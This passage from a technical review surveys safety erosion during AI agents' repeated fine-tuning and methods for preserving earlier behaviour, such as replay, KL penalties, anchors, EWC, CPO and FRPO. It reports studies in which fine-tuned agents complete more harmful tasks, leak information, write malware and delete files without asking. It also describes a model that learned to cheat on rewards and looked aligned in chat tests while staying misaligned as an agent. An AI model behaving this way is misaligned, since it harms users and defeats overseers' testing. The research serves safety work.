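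GRPO uses both a moving reference and a fixed one, as Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*. Its limit on probability ratios compares the policy with the recent copy that generated the responses, which changes during training. Its KL penalty compares the policy with a fixed model, usually the one from before the current stage of training. But if an operator makes the latest checkpoint the reference at the start of each round, that reference moves too. A penalty is also weaker than a limit, because a large enough gain in reward can outweigh it.

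Many continual learning methods have the same gap. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that these methods typically penalise distance from the previous round's weights. Their paper instead measures safety drift from the original model.

A fixed limit on how far behaviour can change across all prompts would eventually block changes that the operator wants, so it makes more sense to apply the limit only to prompts on which behaviour should stay the same. Springer and colleagues define the loss of a safety skill as the fall in the log-probability of the intended responses. They prove that if the original model behaved exactly as intended, this loss equals the forward KL divergence from the original model on prompts that call for the skill.

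### Do different rounds push in the same direction?

Schaul and colleagues found that policy changes mostly reversed in the Atari game Skiing but built up in another, Gravitar. One hypothesis is that different updates would change safety behaviour in the same direction. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text before a much smaller amount of safety training, so fine-tuning of any kind may move them back towards the policy they had before that training.

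Bach and colleagues tested this with Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions and answers. They compared training on the examples with the largest gradients against training on examples with typical gradients. The large-gradient examples left a Qwen model further from its safety-trained version (a KL divergence of 0.25, compared with 0.17 for typical examples) and closer to its pretrained version (0.14, compared with 0.18). A Llama model showed the same pattern. The large-gradient examples were often questions with very short answers, which differ from the longer answers these models normally give.

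This fits the hypothesis, but the more direct evidence is weak. In parts of the last layer, large-gradient examples pushed the weights somewhat more towards their pretrained values than typical examples did, but the effect varied between the two models and was absent from the middle layers. Nobody has yet shown that unrelated tasks usually erode safety along one common direction.

### Why safety can erode while task scores rise

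Refusals can erode through conflicting gradients, as can any skill that a round of fine-tuning doesn't train. If the reward covers only completed database queries, nothing in the training restores the refusals.

The reward can also discourage a safety habit directly. Suppose the software agent succeeds 90% of the time when it deletes files without asking. When it asks first, 5% of users never reply and the task fails, so its success rate falls to about 86%. Training then favours deleting without asking, although nobody intended that.

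Springer and colleagues argue that safety can erode even if the new task's gradient doesn't conflict with it at first. Their argument has three steps:

1. At the start, the gradient has almost no component in the few directions to which the safety skill is sensitive.
2. As the weights move, the gradient changes direction. If its component in the sensitive directions grows in proportion to training time t, the distance moved in those directions grows with t².
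3. The loss of the skill grows with the square of that distance, so it grows with t⁴.

Under the fourth-power law, a loss of 0.0001 after 100 steps would become 0.0016 after 200 and 0.026 after 400. Such a loss could go unnoticed for a long time and then look sudden. The law applies only early in training and only if the new task bends the path in this way. The experiments confirmed that safety depends on a small number of directions, but they did not test the fourth power itself. Movement in those directions generally distinguished harmful from harmless training sets when all the weights were trained, but the link was unclear with LoRA.

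Bach and colleagues describe another reason for sudden failure. A model behaves safely while its weights stay within a certain region, but safety drops sharply at the region's edge. Many small updates might keep the weights inside the region where one large update would move them out, unless the small updates keep moving them toward the same edge. To estimate how close the model is to the edge, Bach and colleagues perturb the weights at random and measure how often attacks succeed. This can give a warning while the refusal rate still looks normal, but it takes a lot of testing.

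### Harmless training data and harmful requests

The problem has been known since at least 2023, when Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama 2 models on ordinary instruction data made them more likely to comply with harmful requests (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports the same weakness in three newer models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. One pass through the Dolly instruction dataset substantially raised their harmfulness, to between 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

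For agents, the clearest results come from Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned language models on harmless demonstrations of web browsing or coding, then gave them both ordinary and harmful tasks. These are some of the results before and after fine-tuning:

| Model and domain | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
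|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 72% → 72% | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Harmful completions rose in all eight combinations of model and domain, and refusals fell in six. The rise in harmful completions partly reflects greater skill, since an agent that can barely use a website can't complete many harmful tasks on it. Qwen, for example, completed four times as many harmful web tasks as before, even though it refused more of them. The Llama coding agent is better evidence of eroded safety, because its refusals nearly disappeared while its success on ordinary tasks did not change.

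Much of the change seems to occur in the first few words of the response. Before fine-tuning, every refusal by Llama on the web tasks began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model gave high probability to words that begin the task. When Hahm and colleagues forced the fine-tuned web agent to begin with "I can't", it refused all the harmful tasks. But its success on ordinary web tasks also fell, from 22% to 10%, so the forced opening didn't restore its ability to tell harmful tasks from ordinary ones. On harmful coding tasks, refusals rose only from 3% to 11%. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise argues that benign fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that triggers refusals, which would explain why safety is easy to damage but can be recovered.

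Fine-tuning can affect some harmful behaviours more than others. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on harmless examples of tool use. In scenarios that tempt an agent to leak information, the model did so 15.5% of the time after training on one dataset and 7.3% after training on another. Both rates were higher than the original model's. Blackmail did not increase, so testing only for blackmail would have missed the rise in leaks, although blackmail was too rare for firm conclusions.

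### Safety during self-training

Most of these experiments compare a model before and after one round of training. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, also tracked safety during training. They studied Absolute Zero, a method that uses no human-written examples. A language model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and earns a reward when running the code confirms its answer.

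They first compared four Qwen2.5 models with versions that had finished this training. Two safety tests measured the share of responses to harmful requests that an automated judge rated safe. A third measured how often the coding models refused to write malware:

| Starting model | HarmBench | SALAD-Bench | Malware requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | |
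| Base, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

HarmBench has 400 requests, so each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points and the smallest fall could be partly due to chance. Every score fell on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000 requests. The models almost stopped refusing malware requests, which is the most worrying result because they had been trained only on harmless code.

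Shao and colleagues then ran the training themselves on the two 7B models for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every 10 steps. The smoothed scores trended downwards, which suggests that the erosion built up gradually. This is more direct evidence of accumulating drift than a before-and-after comparison, but it covers only two models and one test.

They also tested SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising tasks chosen to match its current ability. The share of 140 risky situations in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. On phishing websites the share rose from 18% to 71%, but in situations involving CAPTCHAs it fell from 44% to 13%. The overall figure is more reliable than those for individual types of situation, which had only about 14 cases each.

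These results don't show that self-generated tasks caused the decline. Showing this would require a control model trained for the same length of time, with the same algorithm, on coding problems written by people. Two of the four Qwen models were base models, which haven't had the usual safety training. Some of their "safe" responses may have been poor answers that improved with training. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is too shallow and that the agents come to focus too narrowly on their goals, but they didn't test either explanation.

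Brief extra safety training raised the 7B base model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, most of the way back to 64.0%. But such repairs may not change how a model acts as an agent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on a model that had become misaligned after learning to cheat on its rewards. Safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it was still misaligned when it acted as an agent.

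Agents can also change through their memory and tools while their weights stay fixed, as Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) show in *SEABench*. Metrics based on weights do not detect these changes.

### Preparing a policy for later fine-tuning

Operators can't always control later training, especially when other people fine-tune the model. Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore try to make a behaviour robust before that training starts. Their method, FRPO, looks for a policy that would still earn a high reward after the most damaging change within a KL budget ρ:

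maximise over π: [lowest average reward of any policy Q with KL(Q‖π) ≤ ρ] − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

The β term keeps π close to a fixed reference policy during the robust training itself.

Suppose one policy gives an excellent response (reward 1) 90% of the time and a terrible one (reward 0) the other 10%. Another policy always gives a response worth 0.85. Ordinary training prefers the first, with an average of 0.90. But a later change with a KL of only 0.1 could raise the first policy's share of terrible responses to about 26%, which would lower its average to 0.74. The second policy has no terrible responses to make more common, so FRPO prefers it. For small budgets, the worst case is roughly

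average reward − √(2ρ × variance of reward)

FRPO modifies GRPO by giving more weight to the low-reward responses in a group. A setting λ controls how much more, and when λ is very large, FRPO becomes ordinary GRPO. Sabbaghi and colleagues report that FRPO needs no extra computation.

In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with each method, then fine-tuned it on code. The FRPO column uses the best of seven values of λ:

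| Test | Stage | GRPO | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Before code training | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Mathematics | After code training | 42.3% | 64.5% |
| Coding | After code training | 62.5% | 62.4% |

FRPO kept far more of the mathematical skill than GRPO, and the model learned to code equally well with either method. The other six values of λ also gave better results than GRPO, though the largest was only about two points better.

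In the safety experiments, Mistral and Qwen models trained with FRPO kept higher refusal rates than those trained with GRPO after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions or school mathematics. The FRPO-trained Mistral model still learned the mathematics about as well as the GRPO-trained one, so its safety did not come from resisting the new task. By contrast, a Llama model trained with TAR, an older method that simulates attacks during training, resisted fine-tuning so strongly that it lost much of its general ability.

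Robustness has drawbacks. When later changes were small, GRPO kept a higher safety reward than FRPO because it had optimised the average instead of the worst case. When the later training rewarded helpfulness, the FRPO models stayed safer but became slightly less helpful. FRPO also worked better when the initial safety training could move the policy further from its reference, so protecting the new behaviour may put older behaviour at more risk. Without a correction term that reduces noise in the gradient, training collapsed and the model produced gibberish.

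Each experiment had only one later stage of fine-tuning, which is the main limitation in applying the results to a frequently retrained agent. Most of the 48 fine-tuning settings moved the policy by a KL of 0.02 to 0.3 per token, and above 0.3 the models' helpfulness collapsed. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so four rounds of 0.02 in the same direction would bring the total to 0.32. If the rounds were unrelated, it would take about 15 to reach 0.3.

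## Which training methods preserve earlier behaviour, and what do they cost?

Most methods for preserving behaviour hold something fixed while the agent learns, such as a sample of old data, the policy's outputs or some of its weights. Others change the training schedule so that updates disrupt earlier behaviour less. Every method requires more storage or computation, reduces privacy or slows learning.

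### Replaying old experience

The most direct way to preserve earlier behaviour is to keep training on old data. If half of every batch consists of bug repairs, each update includes the bug-repair gradient, which would be missing from a round of training only on database queries.

Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, showed that replay works well for agents. Their method, CLEAR, mixes new and replayed experience in equal parts. For each step, it stores the observation, action and reward, along with the network's action probabilities and value estimate at the time.

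The agent continues to learn from the old rewards. Since an older policy chose the actions, the algorithm weights each step by the ratio of the action's current probability to its old one, up to a maximum. If that probability has gone from 0.5 to 0.1, the step counts for a fifth as much. CLEAR also penalises changes in the network's outputs on replayed steps:

penalty = 0.01 × KL(old‖current) + 0.005 × (current value estimate − old value estimate)²

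The researchers trained agents on three tasks in a simulated 3D world, switching from one to the next in a repeating cycle. These are the average rewards over the whole of training:

| Training method | Exploring | Collecting | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each task | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| One network, no replay | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| CLEAR | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| CLEAR without the penalty | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |
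| CLEAR with replayed data only | 31.1 | 7.5 | 13.4 |

Replay alone provided most of the benefit, and the penalty added a little more. CLEAR also didn't slow the learning of new tasks. The agent learned a fourth task equally well no matter when in training the researchers introduced it. An agent trained only on replayed data learned that task much less well when it was introduced late, because new experience then made up a small share of the stored data.

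CLEAR's store of past experience can be fairly small. In training that covered 900 million frames, storing a random sample of 5 million gave almost the same scores as storing 450 million, with slightly more forgetting. Unlike many other methods, CLEAR also requires no information about when one task ends and the next begins.

Replay can preserve only what the stored data contain (*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, 2026), and those data can become wrong. *Same State, Different Task* (2021) describes how the same action in the same state can earn different rewards in different tasks. For example, if the software agent's operator starts to penalise long patches, the old data still contain rewards for them. Rolnick and colleagues note that imitating old behaviour can do harm when the available actions change.

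Replay also takes computation. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) object in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* that continuing to train on a large old dataset is slow and expensive. Replay may also conflict with privacy rules, or with an operator's promise to delete customers' code.

#### Replaying a language model's successes

Shen and colleagues use replay against forgetting on a fixed dataset. They save the model's correct responses and add a supervised term to the usual GRPO objective:

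objective = GRPO objective + 0.1 × average log-probability per token of replayed correct responses

The sampling favours prompts that are now hard for the model. A prompt's weight is (1 − p) × c, where p is the model's success rate when it last attempted the prompt in ordinary training. The factor c drops to zero each time the prompt is replayed and returns to 1 over one pass through the training prompts, which prevents the same few prompts from dominating. If c = 1 for both, a prompt with a success rate of 0.25 has a weight of 0.75, six times that of a prompt with a rate of 0.875.

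The researchers tested replay on eight combinations of model and subject. It raised pass@64 in all eight and pass@1 in seven. With the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, replay cut the unrecovered loss from 17.5 to 4.5 points and raised final pass@1 from 34.4% to 41.3%. But it reduced the attained gain from 28.2 to 22.1 points, and the gain fell in six of the eight combinations. Replay seems to limit some new learning, though the model usually ends up better because it keeps more of what it learns.

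Shen and colleagues also compared replay with two alternatives:

- A KL penalty towards the original model. This can't protect anything the model learned later, and it also discourages changes to wrong answers. At high learning rates, ordinary training collapsed and the penalty did not reliably prevent it, while training with replay remained stable. The penalty did better on coding, where the original model could already solve nearly all the problems at least once in 64 attempts.
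- A longer memory for rewards. The algorithm compares each response with the prompt's last 64 or 128 rewards instead of just the current group, so a group of all-correct responses can still give a gradient. This improved pass@1 on coding, but the model forgot much more than with replay.

These experiments use one dataset at a time, so they don't show how well replaying successes preserves an agent's ability to repair bugs while it trains on database queries.

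#### Replaying data the model writes itself

An operator who no longer has the old training data can have the original model generate some. Drayson (2026) did this in *Jupiter-N Technical Report* when fine-tuning an open 120-billion-parameter model on Welsh, British culture and terminal use. About 22% of the training examples were replay, made up of the original model's responses and some of its published training data. The new model's score on a terminal benchmark rose from 43.6% to 52.7%, while its scores on school mathematics and one test of instruction-following stayed about the same. The main comparison is with the original model, so it doesn't show how much of the retention came from replay and how much from the small LoRA update.

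### Keeping outputs close to a reference policy

A KL penalty needs no old data, only a copy of an earlier policy. The usual version is

objective = average reward − β × KL(current‖reference)

with both terms calculated on prompts from the new task. Luo and colleagues argue that this restricts the wrong behaviour. Suppose the reference policy writes correct database queries 20% of the time, a correct query earns 1 and β is 0.5. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies the probability of each correct query by e^(1/β) = 7.4 and then rescales, so it succeeds only 65% of the time. (Developers usually set β to 0.01 or less, which slows learning more than it limits the final result.)

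The KL penalty is computed only on queries and includes no bug repairs. If an update changes a weight that affects bug repairs but not queries, the KL on queries stays the same, so the penalty does nothing to prevent the update from damaging the agent's ability to repair bugs.

In practice, most weights affect both tasks, so the penalty can help indirectly, as it did in Luo and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model. But this protection is unreliable. In *CFA*'s tests, models trained with the penalty lost 7.8% on their worst benchmark in one case and 36% in another.

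#### Distillation on old states

A more direct solution is to train the new policy to reproduce the old policy's outputs on old states. This is a form of distillation, and CLEAR's penalty is an example. The best retention method in Wołczyk and colleagues' robot-arm experiment also worked this way.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, use two networks so that retention doesn't interfere with learning. A "fast" learner trains on the new task. Afterwards, a "meta" learner trains to assign high probability to the actions that the fast learners took in every task so far:

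maximise Σ_i (average log-probability of the stored actions from task i)

For each task, the method stores only about 1–2% of the state–action pairs, taken from the end of training, when the policy is at its best. When a new task arrives, a short trial determines whether the fast learner starts from the meta learner, from its own previous weights or from scratch. The method requires a second network, an extra training phase and known task boundaries. It also assumes that all tasks share the same states and actions, which would rule out adding a new tool.

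#### Content-free anchors

*CFA* proposes that the comparison doesn't need real data at all. Its method has three steps:

1. Generate 1,280 sequences of 2,048 random tokens. These are the anchors.
2. Run the original model on them once. At each position, save the average embedding of the next token, weighted by the model's probabilities. (An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model.)
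3. During training, run the current model on a few anchors at each step and penalise the squared distance between its average embeddings and the saved ones.

The penalty counts most at positions where the original model was choosing between a few plausible tokens.

Using embeddings makes the penalty smaller when a similar token replaces the original. Suppose "big" has the embedding (1, 0), "large" (0.9, 0.1) and "never" (−1, 0). Moving half the probability from "big" to "large" gives a squared distance of 0.005, while moving it to "never" gives 1. KL would be the same for both changes if "large" and "never" started out equally likely.

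Random text can work as an anchor because it passes through many of the same weights as real text. If training changes those weights, the outputs on the anchors usually change too. *CFA* proves that, for small changes, the drift on any skill is at most κ times the drift on the anchors, where κ is the largest ratio of the skill's sensitivity to the anchors' sensitivity over the directions in which training moves the weights. If one of these directions affects the skill but none of the anchors, κ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

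The researchers trained Qwen3-VL models of three sizes on three tasks, one task per model, and tested them on ten other benchmarks. With random anchors, the largest loss on any benchmark ranged from 0.1% to 9.1% of the original score across the nine combinations of size and task. Except for the researchers' own variant with real anchors, every other method they ran on all nine lost at least 36% on some benchmark. Much of this damage did not show in averages over the ten benchmarks, because other scores rose.

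In a test with the smallest model, real anchors protected earlier behaviour better than random ones with only 320 of each. The two were about equal at 640, and random anchors did better in larger sets. This is probably because the real anchors covered only the skills the researchers had thought to include.

The method adds about 11% to the time per step, compared with 37% for GRPO's KL penalty. It avoids storing old data but has to store embeddings. With 2,000 numbers per embedding, 1,280 anchors need about 10 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

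A more serious limitation for the software agent is that random anchors don't reliably protect skills close to the new task. *CFA*'s theory implies that these skills need anchors with relevant content. Bug repair and database queries are both programming, so the agent's operator should probably include some real bug repairs among the anchors.

### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, slows changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks. It adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

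loss = new-task loss + (λ/2) Σ F_k × (θ_k − old θ_k)²

F_k is the Fisher information of weight k, so the penalty approximates the KL divergence on the old task. Suppose two weights start at 0, the new task's loss for each is ½(θ − 1)², and λ = 1. Each weight then settles at 1/(1 + F). An important weight with F = 9 moves only to 0.1, while one with F = 0.1 moves to 0.91.

The operator needs old data to calculate the Fisher values at the end of each round, but can then delete the data. For a model with 4 billion weights, the old weights and Fisher values together take about 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

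EWC's weakness is that its approximation holds only near the old weights. In one 600-step run in *CFA*, training left that region within about 120 steps. EWC matched random anchors in one of the paper's experiments, but in another, a model's score on reading documents fell from 64.4 to 3.8 with EWC. EWC also did clearly worse than CLEAR in Rolnick and colleagues' tests on Atari games.

#### Continual Policy Optimization

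Luo and colleagues' method, CPO, avoids calculating Fisher values by assuming that the weights that moved most during a task are the ones that matter most for it. It works as follows:

1. Train on the first task with ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Measure how far each weight moved during the task. In each weight matrix, add the weights that moved furthest, up to a fixed share, to a protected set.
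3. Train on the next task with a penalty on changes to the protected weights since the last checkpoint:

loss = RL loss + (λ/number of protected weights) × Σ |θ_k − last θ_k|

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 after each task. Weights never leave the protected set.

CPO uses movement because policy-gradient updates tend to be larger for weights that strongly affect the agent's action probabilities, and these weights have high Fisher values. Luo and colleagues show that a weight's expected squared movement is proportional to C_k × F_k, where F_k is its Fisher value and C_k depends on how consistently the rewards push it in one direction. If C_k varies little between weights, ranking them by movement gives the same order as ranking them by Fisher value. Because movement provides only a ranking, CPO penalises all protected weights equally.

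The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's mean accuracy on the five tasks when trained with CPO, two altered versions of CPO, and GSPO, the best of the other reinforcement-learning methods. More than half of CPO's final lead over GSPO came from the navigation task.

| Method | Just trained | Final |
|---|---|---|
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO with randomly chosen weights | 69.2% | 56.2% |
| CPO with squared changes (L2 penalty) | 69.7% | 57.4% |
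| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights hardly helped, so the choice of weights clearly matters. The form of the penalty matters almost as much. A squared penalty exerts almost no force on a weight that has barely moved, which lets many protected weights shift slightly. CPO's penalty exerts the same force at any distance, so a protected weight doesn't move unless the new task's gradient exceeds that force.

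CPO averaged 64.3% on eleven other benchmarks, compared with 59.5% for the original model, but its score on questions about real-world photographs fell from 68.2% to 49.4%.

Two features of CPO could cause problems over many rounds. It penalises changes since the last checkpoint, so small changes can still add up. The set of protected weights also keeps growing, which could make new tasks harder to learn. If each round protected a random 10% of the weights, 88% would be protected after 20 rounds. The weights protected in real rounds probably overlap more than this, but a sequence of five tasks is too short to tell.

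*CFA* reports much worse results for CPO. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with it on medical images lost 64.7% on its worst benchmark, more than it lost with plain GRPO. But CPO protects what a model learned in earlier rounds of reinforcement learning, and this model had none. The researchers instead split a single task into three segments and had CPO protect the weights that had moved in earlier segments. The result still suggests that CPO is a poor way to protect a model's original abilities during its first round.

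Luo and colleagues also used weight decay, a common setting that steadily pulls all weights towards zero. *CFA* found that switching it off modestly improved retention, so operators could try that first.

### Using demonstrations only when the agent fails

Supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but demonstrations are useful when an agent can't yet do a task. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TSRL*, therefore train mainly with reinforcement learning and use a demonstration only when all eight of the agent's attempts at a task fail. GRPO gives no gradient in that case, so the demonstration fills a gap:

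update = RL gradient + λ(t) × supervised gradient (only if all attempts failed)

The weight λ(t) falls steadily to zero over 100 steps. Demonstrations also become rarer as the agent improves, because the share of groups in which all eight attempts fail drops from 66% at a 5% success rate to 0.4% at a 50% success rate.

Fu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on household tasks in a text-based simulation, then on a simulated shopping website, and also in the reverse order. The table shows success rates in percent after the second round, with the old task first:

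| Second round | Household, then shopping | Shopping, then household |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.4 / 2.8 | 64.3 / 24.2 |
| SFT | 69.3 / 18.3 | 29.4 / 64.2 |
| GRPO | 74.2 / 70.0 | 65.0 / 78.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 70.3 / 60.2 | 58.7 / 84.3 |
| TSRL | 75.5 / 74.5 | 68.3 / 85.2 |

TSRL retained up to 9.6 points more performance on the old task than SFT followed by GRPO. But training with GRPO alone caused almost no forgetting here, so TSRL's main advantage over GRPO is that the agent learned the new task better.

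The schedule affects performance. When the agent trained only on the household tasks, its success rate was 63.5% with a constant λ of 1, 80.9% with the full method and 74.4% with GRPO and no demonstrations. Using demonstrations more often, such as whenever half the attempts failed, also lowered performance. The operator needs no old data but does need good demonstrations of the new task, and Fu and colleagues kept only those that earned the maximum reward.

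### Protecting the policy or its training data

Many agents first learn from a fixed dataset and then improve through practice. The operator can try to preserve the policy or keep replaying the dataset, and researchers have reported success with both. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, propose a simple rule for choosing, which is to compare the policy's average return with the average return in the dataset and protect whichever is higher. They distinguish three regimes:

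- Superior: the policy is better than the data, so stay close to the policy.
- Inferior: the data are better than the policy, so replay the data.
- Comparable: the two are about equally good, so either should work.

To describe what happens during practice, they split the agent's best performance into three parts:

best performance = prior level + stability + plasticity

The prior level is the higher of the two starting returns. Stability is the fall from that level to the lowest point during training, and plasticity is the rise from the lowest point to the highest. If the dataset's average return is 0.60 and the policy's is 0.40, and the policy drops to 0.25 during training before reaching 0.80, the three parts are 0.60, −0.35 and 0.55, which add up to 0.80. The equation is true by definition, so evidence for the rule has to come from experiments.

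Li and colleagues compared two methods centred on the policy with two centred on the data. They used 63 settings, which combined 21 datasets for simulated robots and mazes with three ways of learning from them. They ran each method ten times per setting, then compared the better method of each type. One policy-centred method collected 5,000 steps of new experience before the first update. Both data-centred methods drew half of each batch from the old dataset, and one also reset the network's weights first.

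| Regime | Prediction correct |
|---|---|
| Superior | 24 of 32 |
| Inferior | 19 of 23 |
| Comparable | 2 of 8 |

Most of the other results narrowly missed the prediction, and only three were the opposite of it. The low score for the comparable regime is less serious than it looks, because the average difference between the two kinds of method was below 0.1 in six of the eight settings.

In the 23 settings where the policy was worse than the data, combining replay with a penalty on unfamiliar actions generally did worse than replay alone, apparently because the combination left the policy too little room to learn. Resetting the network beat ordinary replay in 13 of those settings.

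An operator can use the rule to choose a type of method, but still has to find out which version works best. Li and colleagues also measured performance only on the task the agent was practising. A reset that helps with database queries would erase the language model's ability to repair bugs, along with everything else it knows.

The companion article *RL Fine-Tuning Is a Stability–Plasticity Problem* suggests that language models are often at least as good as their fine-tuning data, which could explain why many developers drop those data during reinforcement learning. Robots and models working on very hard problems are more often worse than their demonstrations. The article does not test this idea, but the idea fits the results of TSRL, which uses demonstrations only on tasks where the agent's current success rate is close to zero.

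Suppose the software agent repairs 60% of bugs, and its operator has a set of expert repairs that succeed 95% of the time. Under the rule, the operator should replay the repairs. If the data instead come from ordinary users and succeed 40% of the time, the operator should keep the agent close to its existing policy. But a dataset with a low average may still contain many excellent repairs, and filtering out the failures first, as Shen and colleagues do, could make it worth replaying.

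### Comparing the methods

| Method | What to store | What it protects | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | Old experience and the policy's outputs | Tasks in the store | Up to half of each batch; privacy |
| Replay of successes | Correct responses | Problems already solved | Often smaller gains during training |
| KL penalty on new task | Reference policy | Old tasks only indirectly | Slower learning; 37% more time per step in one test |
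| Fast and meta learners | 1–2% of old state–action pairs | All earlier tasks | Second network; known task boundaries |
| Content-free anchors | Saved outputs on random text | General abilities, less so those close to the new task | 11% more time per step |
| EWC | Old weights and Fisher values | Old tasks, while weights stay close | Extra calculations on old data |
| CPO | Last weights and a list of protected ones | Earlier rounds of RL | More restricted weights each round |
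| TSRL | Demonstrations of the new task | Old tasks only indirectly | Collecting good demonstrations |

The published scores measure different things, so they don't show which method is best. CPO's 67.3% is the average accuracy on five tasks after training on all of them in sequence. The 9.1% for content-free anchors is the largest relative loss on any of ten benchmarks after training on one task. Shen and colleagues measured losses on the same kind of problem the model was practising. Rolnick and colleagues averaged rewards over all of training, including when the agent was still learning.

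*CFA* includes one small experiment that directly compares protecting data, outputs and weights. A three-layer network learned to recognise clothing and then trained on digits with GRPO, which cut its accuracy on clothing from 88.7% to 16.7%. Replaying real clothing images kept that accuracy at 86.6%, and using random anchors kept it at 86.4%. None of the twelve methods tested that change the optimizer or restrict how the weights move, including CPO, kept it above about 54%.

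## How can a frequently retrained agent be tested while its environment changes?

If a retrained agent scores lower than its predecessor used to, the policy may have got worse or the environment may have got harder. An operator can usually tell which by running both policies in the old and new versions of the environment. Small losses take thousands of trials to detect, so when releases are frequent, they can add up before anyone notices them.

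### Two policies in two environments

Suppose the software agent repairs 80% of bugs until an update to a popular library changes how many commands behave. The operator retrains the agent, and the new policy repairs 75% of bugs. These are the success rates of both policies with both versions of the library:

| | Old environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| New policy | 0.60 | 0.75 |

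The visible fall is only 0.05, but the table shows three larger changes:

- Harder environment: the update lowers the old policy's success rate from 0.80 to 0.55, a change of −0.25.
- Adaptation: retraining raises success in the new environment from 0.55 to 0.75, a change of +0.20.
- Forgetting: retraining lowers success in the old environment from 0.80 to 0.60, a change of −0.20.

The visible fall is the sum of the effects of the harder environment and the adaptation. It doesn't include the forgetting, which affects only people who still use the old library. An operator who undid the retraining, believing it had caused the fall, would lower success in the new environment to 0.55.

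"Harder" here means harder for the old policy. The new policy does better in the new environment than in the old one. To judge whether the environment has become harder in general, the operator would need to know the best achievable score in each. Training a copy of the original model only in the new environment would give a rough estimate.

The four scores are comparable only if they all come from the same set of bugs, because last spring's 0.80 may reflect easier ones. For a software agent, the operator can save a copy of the old environment, including its libraries and tools. A robot's operator can't undo the wear on a joint, so they may have to use a simulator or compare the two policies' actions on recorded states. In the new environment, the best test is to assign live requests to the two policies at random over the same period, so that any further change affects both.

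### When the forgetting matters

The forgetting matters more if the old conditions return often. Let q be the share of future requests that involve the old library. The old policy would succeed at a rate of 0.80q + 0.55(1 − q), and the new one at 0.60q + 0.75(1 − q). The new policy is better whenever q is below one half. With q = 0.1, its average success rate is 0.735, compared with 0.575 for the old policy. Keeping both checkpoints and sending each request to the better one would give 0.755, if the operator can tell which library a request involves.

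*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that a good agent can forget information it will need again, as long as it can relearn that information quickly. Whether this is acceptable depends on how long the information stays useful. Suppose the old library comes back into use and the agent needs 1,000 requests to raise its success rate steadily from 0.60 to 0.80. It loses about 100 successes while relearning, which is 1% of requests if the old conditions last for 10,000 requests, but 10% if they last for only 1,000. The paper also reports that forgetting became more beneficial as networks got smaller, presumably because smaller networks had less room for information that was no longer useful.

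This argument is weaker for safety habits. An agent that has stopped asking for confirmation before deleting files may relearn the habit quickly, but that won't restore the files it deleted in the meantime.

### Dynamic regret

In a fixed environment, researchers can compare an agent with the single best policy. In a changing one, there may be no such policy, so they compare it with the best policy at each moment. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook, calls the total shortfall dynamic regret:

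dynamic regret = Σ_t (expected reward of the best policy at time t − expected reward of the agent's policy at time t)

Suppose a library update arrives at the start of week three, and the best possible success rates over four weeks are 0.85, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.80. If the agent scores 0.80, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.75, its dynamic regret is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.40. More than half of that regret comes from the week of the update.

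How low the regret can be depends on how much the environment changes. The variation budget measures this by adding up the differences between the environment at each time and the one before:

variation budget = Σ_t distance(environment at t, environment at t − 1)

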